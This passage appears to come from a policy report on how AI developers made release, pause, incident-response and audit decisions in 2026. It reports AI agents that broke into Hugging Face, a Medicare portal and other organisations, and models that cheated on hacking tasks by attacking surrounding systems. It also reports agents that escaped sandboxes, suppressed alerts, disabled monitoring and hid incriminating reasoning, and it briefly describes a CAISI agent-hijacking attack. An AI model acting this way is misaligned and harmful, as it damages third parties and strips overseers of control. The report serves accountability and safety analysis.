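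The company also tested whether Astra would attack systems without permission, as other OpenAI models had done to Hugging Face in July. It gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI did not state how many tests it ran, and even if Astra made no attempts in 100 tests, its true rate could still be about 3%. In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged the more serious kinds of misbehaviour about half as often in Astra as in Sol, so the problem was smaller but probably still present.

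OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released Astra on 3 September. Ordinary customers got a version that refuses advanced cyberattack work, while a small group of testers got access to those abilities. OpenAI had announced the Critical rating two days earlier but declined to give a launch date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Outsiders therefore had two days to respond to the rating, and OpenAI held back the detailed results until launch.

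OpenAI does not quantify the remaining risk or give the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation in either its announcement of the rating or its launch summary. It does disclose in the summary that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, because Astra has more control over its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it acts) and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but the difficulty of monitoring Astra weakens one of the safeguards that the release relies on. As a result, OpenAI's published case that Astra is safe to release is stronger for the risk from malicious customers than for the risk that Astra itself is misaligned.

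### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests. OpenAI mentions the decision only briefly in its November account of how it manages frontier risk.

OpenAI probably based the decision on the requirement for adequate safeguards against misaligned behaviour at the Critical level, but it does not appear to have published the scores, the pass mark or the names of the people who decided. Publishing such results would help other developers, and OpenAI could describe most failures to obey instructions without helping attackers.

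Only four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model and singled out how well it kept to what it was authorised to do. A developer evidently can't assume that the next version of a model will also get good results. The decision is also decent evidence that failed tests can stop a commercial launch at OpenAI.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. It built the model to find and exploit security flaws so that defenders can fix them first, and rated it Critical, one level above GPT-5.6 Cyber. According to OpenAI's evidence, as reported by CNA, the model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla considered high severity, and had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown.

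Astra and GPT-6 Cyber have the same rating but different safeguards. OpenAI relies on the public version of Astra to refuse dangerous work. GPT-6 Cyber is meant to do that work, so the argument for releasing it depends on who the customers are. OpenAI's framework allows the release if the people with access will not use the model to cause severe harm. This makes sense for a bank's security team, which needs realistic attacks to test its defences, but it fails if a criminal takes over the team's account or a team member sells the results.

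OpenAI gave Linux's maintainers details of 304 critical findings, with proposed fixes. Even if all 304 were among the 588 unknown flaws with working attacks, 284 others would remain. CNA's report does not state how many of those the maintainers know about, how many customers there are, or how they were vetted. OpenAI planned to expand access within weeks to everyone it had approved for Daybreak Red, its programme for advanced security work. An argument that relies on careful selection gets weaker as the group grows, so each expansion should need a new decision.

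### Claude Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's weapons thresholds

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, according to Reuters. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and the company reports its conclusions about a model in that model's system card.

A model crosses the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model in place of a specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from the few hundred in the world. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

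Developers can't test whether a model helps experts make a new pathogen by having them make one, so they use partial substitutes. Suppose five of ten expert teams complete a safe but difficult design task with a model, and two of ten complete it without the model. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in six. Even if the gap were real, the testers would have to decide whether the model had replaced a world-leading specialist or merely saved the teams some reading.

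Crossing either threshold would not by itself stop Anthropic from releasing a model. At the lower threshold, the company promises to maintain its existing protections, including filters on dangerous answers, controls on who can bypass them, and security against theft of the weights. At the higher threshold, it extends that promise to a wider range of uses but does not commit to the tougher standard it recommends for the industry.

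The finding on Opus 5.5 therefore affects which protections Anthropic must provide more than whether it may sell the model. This makes it easier for staff to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, because admitting it won't stop the launch. It also means that outsiders have to examine the protections as closely as the finding. Anthropic can redact details that would help an attacker from its risk reports, but it must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to explain it briefly.

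### Reviews before internal deployment

Staff may give a model access to code, messages and the internet months before any customer sees it. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that the Hugging Face incident and Astra's early results were signs of growing risk and had made its work on safeguards throughout training more urgent.

On 28 September, OpenAI called for safety documents during reinforcement learning and published guidelines that cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody can fully predict.

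The November account extends the reviews to three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems. It tests the model's alignment before internal deployment and adds protections against misuse before public release. The company accepts that the extra evidence it now requires will slow releases, according to IThome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026).

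Models are hardest to make safe by isolation during internal use. IThome reports that OpenAI's models in research have no live internet connection, while those in internal use may have wider access to the internet, Slack, code and company infrastructure. OpenAI therefore has to rely more on the model's behaviour and on real-time monitoring for attempts to bypass restrictions or send sensitive information to places the company has not authorised.

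OpenAI already had a version of this review for Astra, which had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. But restricting internal use can make failures harder to find, since OpenAI discovered the failures in its long-running model that July through limited internal use. A developer could reduce this problem by first letting 20 trained staff use the model and giving it read-only access to a copy of the company's code, then adding permissions as evidence accumulates. A single approval for "internal use" would be too broad, because a model that summarises documents for one team is much less dangerous than one that can change the company's security software.

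Anthropic's policy puts more emphasis on explaining these decisions afterwards. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The public can then examine the decision, but by then the model may have been in use for a month.

Outsiders know little about how OpenAI's reviews work in practice. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Transluce, an independent evaluator, will see some of OpenAI's safety case documents. The two also plan to examine, in early 2027, how test results inform releases. Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders know least about.

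### How release decisions go wrong

Vague thresholds let people with the same evidence reach opposite conclusions. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks, for example, depends on how many systems count as "many" and which attacks count as new. OpenAI's published examples for Astra came from browsers and an operating system. A manager who wanted an unrestricted launch could have argued that these were not "many" systems and that the methods were not new. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but other companies may not, and a definition that relies on the company's caution is a weak safeguard.

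Developers can reduce the problem by writing examples that fall just above and just below each threshold before they test. They can also treat a model as dangerous until there is evidence that it isn't, as OpenAI did in August when it tightened controls because it could not rule out the danger. If the suspicion is wrong, researchers lose time and customers get a more restricted product. For a model that might attack electricity networks, that still seems better than wrongly treating it as safe.

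Deadline pressure can also weaken safety testing in less obvious ways. Suppose a model fails an important safety test four days before launch, and engineers make a small change and rerun the test until it passes. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing each run, it has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three runs. The final report may mention only the pass, even though nobody has lied. Companies should record every run and decide in advance how many passes they need.

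California has accused OpenAI of giving in to such pressure. Its lawsuit alleges an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The delays to Astra and the shelving of its successor are evidence against this, but a company that resists a deadline when the danger is obvious may still give in when the evidence is worrying but less clear. Competition makes deadlines harder to resist. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* reported OpenAI's complaint that its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to decide on them without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

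Companies can also change the standard once they know the result. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework eleven days after it first suspected that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the rewrite as an admission that the old rules were out of date. OpenAI added stricter controls, but the people revising the rules already knew roughly how Astra performed.

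Anthropic can similarly change its policy on the day it launches a model. The board must approve any change after consulting the Trust, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. The policy also says that Anthropic cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. That is honest about the state of the science, but it gives outsiders fewer fixed criteria for noticing when a standard has changed.

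Companies should be able to change their release rules, because a ban on changes would force them to keep rules they know to be wrong. When they change the rules, they could assess any model already in testing under both the old and the new rules and publish both results. If a model passes only under the new rules, the board should ask what the company learned that justifies the difference, and whether it would have made the same change if the model had passed under the old rules.

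## Responding to incidents and reporting them

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face detected, contained and announced the attack before OpenAI realised that its own tests were responsible. A company in OpenAI's position has to stop the activity, warn the people affected, report to the authorities, investigate, fix the cause and decide when to start again. It should decide in advance who has authority over each step, because an engineer who needs permission during the night will probably wait until morning.

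### Who should have authority

| Step | Who should have authority in advance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Any employee can open an incident | The person who notices a problem may not know how serious it is |
| Stop | The security officer on call, without asking the team that owns the work | Delay can cost far more than a false alarm |
| Tell those affected | The head of security, within a fixed number of hours | Victims can protect themselves before anyone knows the full story |
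| Tell the authorities | A named lawyer, with a deputy | Some legal deadlines are only a few days |
| Investigate | Someone who did not run the work or approve its safeguards, reporting to the board | People tend to go easy on their own decisions |
| Correct | The executive in charge of the system, with another team checking the repair | A repair can miss the cause |
| Resume | An executive outside the team that owns the work, and the board's safety committee in the worst cases | The team that is losing time should not judge its own repair |

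It should be easier to stop work than to restart it. Suppose stopping costs $200,000 in lost computing time, and an alert has a 5% chance of being real. Stopping is worthwhile if it would prevent more than $4 million in damage when the alert is real. A break-in at another company could easily cause more than that.

OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind in August. After its most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert may take another 30 minutes to arrive, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour.

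IThome reports that OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. Work also ends automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The automatic stop avoids human hesitation, but only if the monitoring works. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

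### The breach of Hugging Face

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an incident and begins repairs |
| 8 July | With tests running again, agents get back onto the internet |
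| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and widen their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

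OpenAI had about six weeks between the first warning and the break-in. The leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know how much the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and testing resumed. If the May report had gone to someone with the power to suspend all similar tests, that person could have asked, before anyone restarted the tests, why agents were leaving their permitted environment.

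OpenAI already had an incident response plan, but it did not get the May warning to the right people. The company's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May, lists employee reports as one way to detect incidents and describes how staff should assess them. OpenAI's published summary includes no internal time limits, and the company promises only to meet legal deadlines.

OpenAI also had monitoring that could have helped, but it did not run such monitoring on these tests at the time. It later estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

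OpenAI published its first report one day after making the connection. It updated the report on 28 July to add that agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services, and for a few accounts in other tests (OpenAI, 2026). By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The first report was therefore far from complete, but publishing it early was right because other companies could start checking their systems.

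METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI models, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the warning in May, the response on 5 July or the six days after 13 July when OpenAI still had not noticed the attack. Outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account of the management failures.

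Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The security research firm IANS went further in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), which found large gaps in monitoring and governance and said OpenAI's report left open what standards the whole industry should adopt.

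### OpenAI's training pauses

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running research tasks in which they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work separately before letting that work resume. It also isolated the research model mainly responsible for the breach.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while staff used smaller runs to test the safeguards and look for evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI had explained what kind of evidence it wanted but had not published a standard that outsiders could use to judge whether the run was ready.

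The next pause began on 20 September, when another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models that day, whereas in July it had taken more than a week to notice the break-in. It then assigned teams of agents to search for ways out of its research systems. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such tests are now part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can go ahead.

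OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, described what the tests had found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents had escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out hidden routes that are harder to exploit, and OpenAI both set the test and decided that it had passed.

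METR and Redwood had also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. On 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed, they disclosed several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, using saved copies of web pages instead. It plans to keep this restriction until its safeguards improve enough, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company has not said what would count as enough.

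### Anthropic's breaches and the Medicare portal

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency identified the models on 31 July as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. According to Reuters, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September, so its first count was incomplete.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its later six-week delay to training new models was a separate measure, which Anthropic said it had decided on independently of any security incident, according to InfoCom.

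OpenAI's slowest known notification concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's agents gained access to a Medicare portal in June. The company learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

| | Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Three organisations (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from access to disclosure or notice | About 10 days | 72 to 101 days | At least three months for the earliest tests |
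| Time after the company knew | One day | 10 to 40 days | Unclear |
| Openness | A technical report and an independent report with a narrow scope | Notice to the government | A public disclosure and a later post on changes |
| Who ordered a pause | Not named | No separate pause known | Not named |

OpenAI disclosed fastest when the victim had already gone public. Hugging Face was looking for the attacker, so staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI as well as wrong. The Medicare notice is probably a better guide to how OpenAI handled an incident with less public pressure, although it may have spent part of the delay establishing what had happened.

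OpenAI published more detail about its worst incident than Anthropic did about its breaches, but California says OpenAI has not been open enough. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the attorney general's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times in testing but did not answer detailed questions about those incidents. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigators. OpenAI says it has been transparent and has dealt constructively with the attorney general. No court has tested the allegations.

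Neither company appears to have named the person who ordered its pauses. OpenAI says it regularly briefed the board's Safety and Security Committee on the controls it introduced in July, but this does not show that the committee chose them. OpenAI's new rules specify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, but the company has not published which roles have those powers. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the board used its authority or only heard about decisions afterwards.

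### Deadlines for telling the authorities

The two state laws require reports of "critical safety incidents", while the EU Code uses the broader term "serious incidents".

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of weights; or deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk | Largely the same as California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; or serious cybersecurity breaches |
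| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |

California shortens its reporting deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and companies then report to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The state's category for incidents involving deception excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

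Under the EU Code, the deadline for the first report runs from when the company learns that its model was involved in an incident. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This lets the company report a suspicion quickly and explain the cause later.

The Medicare case illustrates how these deadlines would work. OpenAI learned of the access sometime in August, so its notice on 10 September came too late for a 72-hour or five-day limit. It would have met a 15-day limit only if it had found out on or after 26 August. Even then, telling Australia would not have satisfied a duty to tell officials in California, New York or Brussels.

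In practice, none of the three clearly required a report:

- **SB 53** was in force, but unauthorised access to a website is not enough. Unless the access led to death, injury or catastrophic harm, California would have had to show that the model deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.
- **The RAISE Act** would not have applied, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition would probably have excluded the case anyway.
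- **The EU Code** is the best fit, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. But the victim was in Australia, and the AI Act generally excludes testing before a model reaches the EU market. If the agents ran on an unreleased model, OpenAI would have had a strong argument that it owed no report.

Australia's privacy law would not have filled this gap, because it requires the organisation that holds the data to report a serious breach, and that organisation may not know about the breach until the developer tells it.

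All three deadlines also start only once the company learns of an incident. If OpenAI had reviewed its records in October instead of August, it could have told Australia a month later without missing any deadline. Lawmakers could require developers to monitor risky tests and search their logs within a set time. A developer can also set its own rule, such as telling any outside organisation within 72 hours of finding good evidence that the developer's agents got into its systems. Under that rule, Australia would have heard by 3 September at the latest.

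### What a useful pause needs

Suppose an AI agent gets into a supplier's payroll system during a training run. The developer announces a two-week pause in "frontier training". One team stops its run, another keeps testing the same model because the pause covers only training, and a third moves its work to a slightly smaller model. Training resumes after two weeks, although nobody has found out how the agent got in.

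To avoid this, the company has to state which models the pause covers and whether it includes training, tests and internal use. It should also say what can continue, since engineers may need to run the model to find the fault. OpenAI's two-week pause in August covered models intended for release, but the model mainly responsible for the breach was for research only. OpenAI placed separate restrictions on that model and other risky research. In September it stopped a broader range of work.

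One person also needs the authority to impose the pause, and another needs the authority to end it. In the payroll example, the security officer on call could stop every run that uses the same computing environment. The head of research could argue for a restart but not approve it. If the two disagreed, the board's safety committee would decide within a set number of days, so that an unresolved dispute did not prolong the pause indefinitely.

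The company should set the criteria for restarting the system before engineers finish the repair. The criteria might require engineers to explain how the agent got in, reproduce the failure safely and show that the same method no longer works. A separate team could then spend five days looking for other ways in, and an outside evaluator could check the most important repairs. Waiting a fixed two weeks gives staff a deadline but doesn't show that the system is safe.

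OpenAI's September pause came closest to this design. It had a broad scope, and staff tried to defeat the repaired system. But the public did not learn the details until three weeks after the restart, and METR and Redwood's comments show that outsiders had not checked all the repairs. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI called for safety documents. These would help if they included pass marks set in advance, because it would then be harder to lower the standard when a delay gets expensive.

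### Did governance work?

Both companies stopped valuable work before any court ordered them to. OpenAI accepted delays to its research, extended its monitoring and later held back a model that had exceeded its authorised limits. Its response also improved in September, when it paused on the day of the incident.

Critics can point out that OpenAI made its largest changes only after its agents had attacked another company. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general called the July breach "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That is a fair point about misaligned models in general, but it does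 not explain why the May warning led to no action or why monitoring was off.

The critics are right about the July incident. OpenAI had a warning, an incident plan and a monitoring system that would probably have caught the agents, and it used none of them in time. The pause limited further damage but could not help Hugging Face. OpenAI's response in September is better evidence for the companies' side, because it acted on a much smaller incident without waiting for a victim to announce it. It probably would not have done so without the July incident.

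## Hiring outside auditors and evaluators

An outside auditor or evaluator can give a board, a regulator or a customer a second opinion on what a developer's managers claim. Six large AI companies have promised to hire one by 31 December 2026. The word "audit" covers several kinds of work, though, and an expert who spends a month attacking a model may learn nothing about whether its developer follows its own rules.

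### Testing, checking and judging

Suppose a developer plans to sell a model with strong biology skills. Its framework requires a filter to check every answer and block at least 95% of dangerous questions in tests. An outsider could test whether the filter meets the 95% target, check whether it was always switched on, or judge whether 95% is enough.

| Job | Access needed | Standard applied | Honest conclusion |
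|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model | The model with and without its safeguards, its reasoning, and several weeks before launch | A stated list of dangerous tasks and attacks | "We got past the filter in these ways and found no others in the time we had" |
| Check whether the company followed its framework | Logs, approvals, incident records and interviews with staff | The company's own written rules | "In the sample we examined, the company kept its rules, with these exceptions" |
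| Judge whether the framework is good enough | Threat models, the full risk report and the reasons for each threshold | No agreed standard, so the reviewer has to state her own | "In our opinion, these rules would (or would not) keep the risk low" |

Evaluators need one version of a model that rarely refuses, so they can find out what it can do, and the version customers will get, so they can attack its filter. If a team has only the customer version and ten days, even an honest report that it found nothing is weak evidence about what an attacker could do in six months.

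An auditor who checks compliance may never use the model. She usually examines a sample of records, and the size of the sample limits what she can conclude. If the filter was off on 5% of the developer's servers, the chance that 20 servers picked at random would all have it on is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 60 servers, the chance falls to about 5%.

An auditor also has to find out whether controls work as well as whether they exist. On 20 September 2026, an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). An auditor who checked only that the company had a kill switch would have passed it.

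Judging the framework itself is the hardest of these jobs, because two experts can read the same evidence and disagree about how much risk is too much. It also matters most when the rules are weak. Under xAI's 2025 framework, for example, an auditor checking only compliance could have truthfully certified a model as compliant even if it gave dishonest answers almost half the time.

### The White House accord

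On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Each company committed to four layers of control:

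- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, and that stop them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

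The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to an analysis on the legal website Mondaq, it carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. It also sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence and no duty to publish what they find. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the government will not appoint a common auditor, and there is no single testing method.

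The White House announced the first dates on 3 December, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire their external auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

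On this timetable, a company could hire its auditor a month before there are any standards for the auditor to check. None of the deadlines is for completing an audit, so all six companies could meet every one before an auditor had read any logs. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls.

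The wording also narrows the auditor's job. The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has the outsider assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so an auditor could confirm that a filter blocks 95% of dangerous questions, as planned, without having to judge whether the plan was adequate.

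Companies' earlier promises to the White House suggest that such commitments may not outlast the president who received them. In 2023, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic made voluntary commitments to President Biden that covered outside security testing. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments, and only some explicitly said yes (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which doesn't mean they had abandoned the commitments, and both continued to test their models.

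### What the law requires

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Its successor, SB 53, only requires them to describe how they use outside assessors, so a developer can comply even if it hardly uses any.

Illinois's SB 315 requires AI developers to undergo safety audits, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) singles out the state for this requirement. Companies that signed the accord also committed to audits, but that commitment is not legally binding.

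California's new laws create a process for validating AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. A 2025 draft of AB 1405, the bill to set up an auditor registry, would have required anyone carrying out an AI audit mandated by state law to enrol with a state agency first, and would have let the public report auditors' misconduct. A registry like this makes it easier to find out who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained about them, but it can't make developers hire auditors, and enrolment doesn't prove that an auditor is skilled.

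The EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed rules on outside testing. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar in safety to one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A company that skips outside testing because it found no qualified evaluators must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

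Few organisations can do this work, so that exception could excuse many companies. But the Code's other rules are better than the accord's. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office any reports from outside evaluators, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. Signatories also send the AI Office their frameworks, so a public body can judge whether those frameworks are good enough.

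| | Accord | Illinois SB 315 | California registry | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main demand | An outsider checks whether controls work | Safety audits | Validation of AI auditors | Outsiders test models for systemic risk |
| Legal force | None | State law | State law | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the AI Act |
| Main gap | Says nothing about who counts as independent | Applies in one state | Does not by itself make anyone hire an auditor | Exception if no evaluator is available |

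More rules on independent evaluation may follow. On 10 November 2026, Australia announced that it would require frontier companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the plan has no start date and does not define which models it covers. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes new proposals in California for independent monitors at AI laboratories, and an updated version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that includes independent evaluation.

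### Reviews already under way

Government institutes in the United States and Britain have tested models before and after release since 2024. In 2025, the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

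This is a strong example of outside testing because the testers had access and could show exactly how the attack worked, so OpenAI had no grounds to dispute the finding. The institutes' main limit is capacity. Industry insiders worry that CAISI lacks the money and expertise to examine increasingly complex models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Some of those insiders have an interest in making this criticism because they want to set up an alternative.

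When Anthropic introduced its risk reports in February 2026, it promised outside review only if a model was "highly capable" and Anthropic had heavily redacted the report. To count as highly capable, a model had to be able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. The reviewers would consider whether the redactions changed the report's conclusions. Separately, a third party checks once a year whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments.

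Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, objected that with triggers this narrow, Anthropic would mostly be assessing itself. Anthropic argued that no well-established organisations existed to do broader reviews. Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them. They have a point, because few people will start a firm to review risk reports if no developer has promised to buy a review.

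In April, Anthropic began letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review even when the narrow conditions for one don't apply. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, but it depends on Anthropic to propose good ones.

The clearest public disagreement between a reviewer and a developer was between METR and Anthropic, over whether Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold for automated research by mid-July. In its 10 November filing, Anthropic moved towards METR's view, but the reasons it gave don't show how much METR's objection contributed.

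OpenAI took a day to fix the flaws CAISI found because anyone could reproduce them. METR's objection was about how to estimate a rate of progress, which is harder to settle. Disagreements like this will become more common as reviewers move from testing models to judging a company's reasoning. A developer can delay its answer to them if nobody has set a deadline.

### Evaluators inside the company

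When Amodei called for slower AI development in September, he promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" at Anthropic, according to ETV Bharat. OpenAI's arrangement with the evaluator Transluce is more limited and does not let Transluce publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

An embedded evaluator can see work before managers write a report about it. METR and Redwood examined only the week of the Hugging Face attack. Someone with permanent access might have seen the warning in May and asked why tests were continuing.

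Permanent access can also make an evaluator less independent. In banking, for example, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors dismissed her in 2012 because she would not soften a finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. Whoever was right, people who work beside a company every day, and their employers, have reasons to stay on good terms with it.

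The terms of an agreement matter more than whether it calls evaluators "embedded". "Employee-level" access could mean what the roughly 200 Anthropic employees who receive complete risk reports can see, or what the rest of the staff, who get a redacted version, can see. A strong agreement would also let evaluators take concerns directly to the board's safety committee and say publicly if the company cut off their access.

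According to Fladgate, Musk has suggested that competing laboratories test one another's models before release. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Rivals have the skill, computing power and motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, or to go easy on a competitor that will test their own model in turn. Testing before release would also require each company to show a rival what it was about to sell.

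### The standards body that developers want

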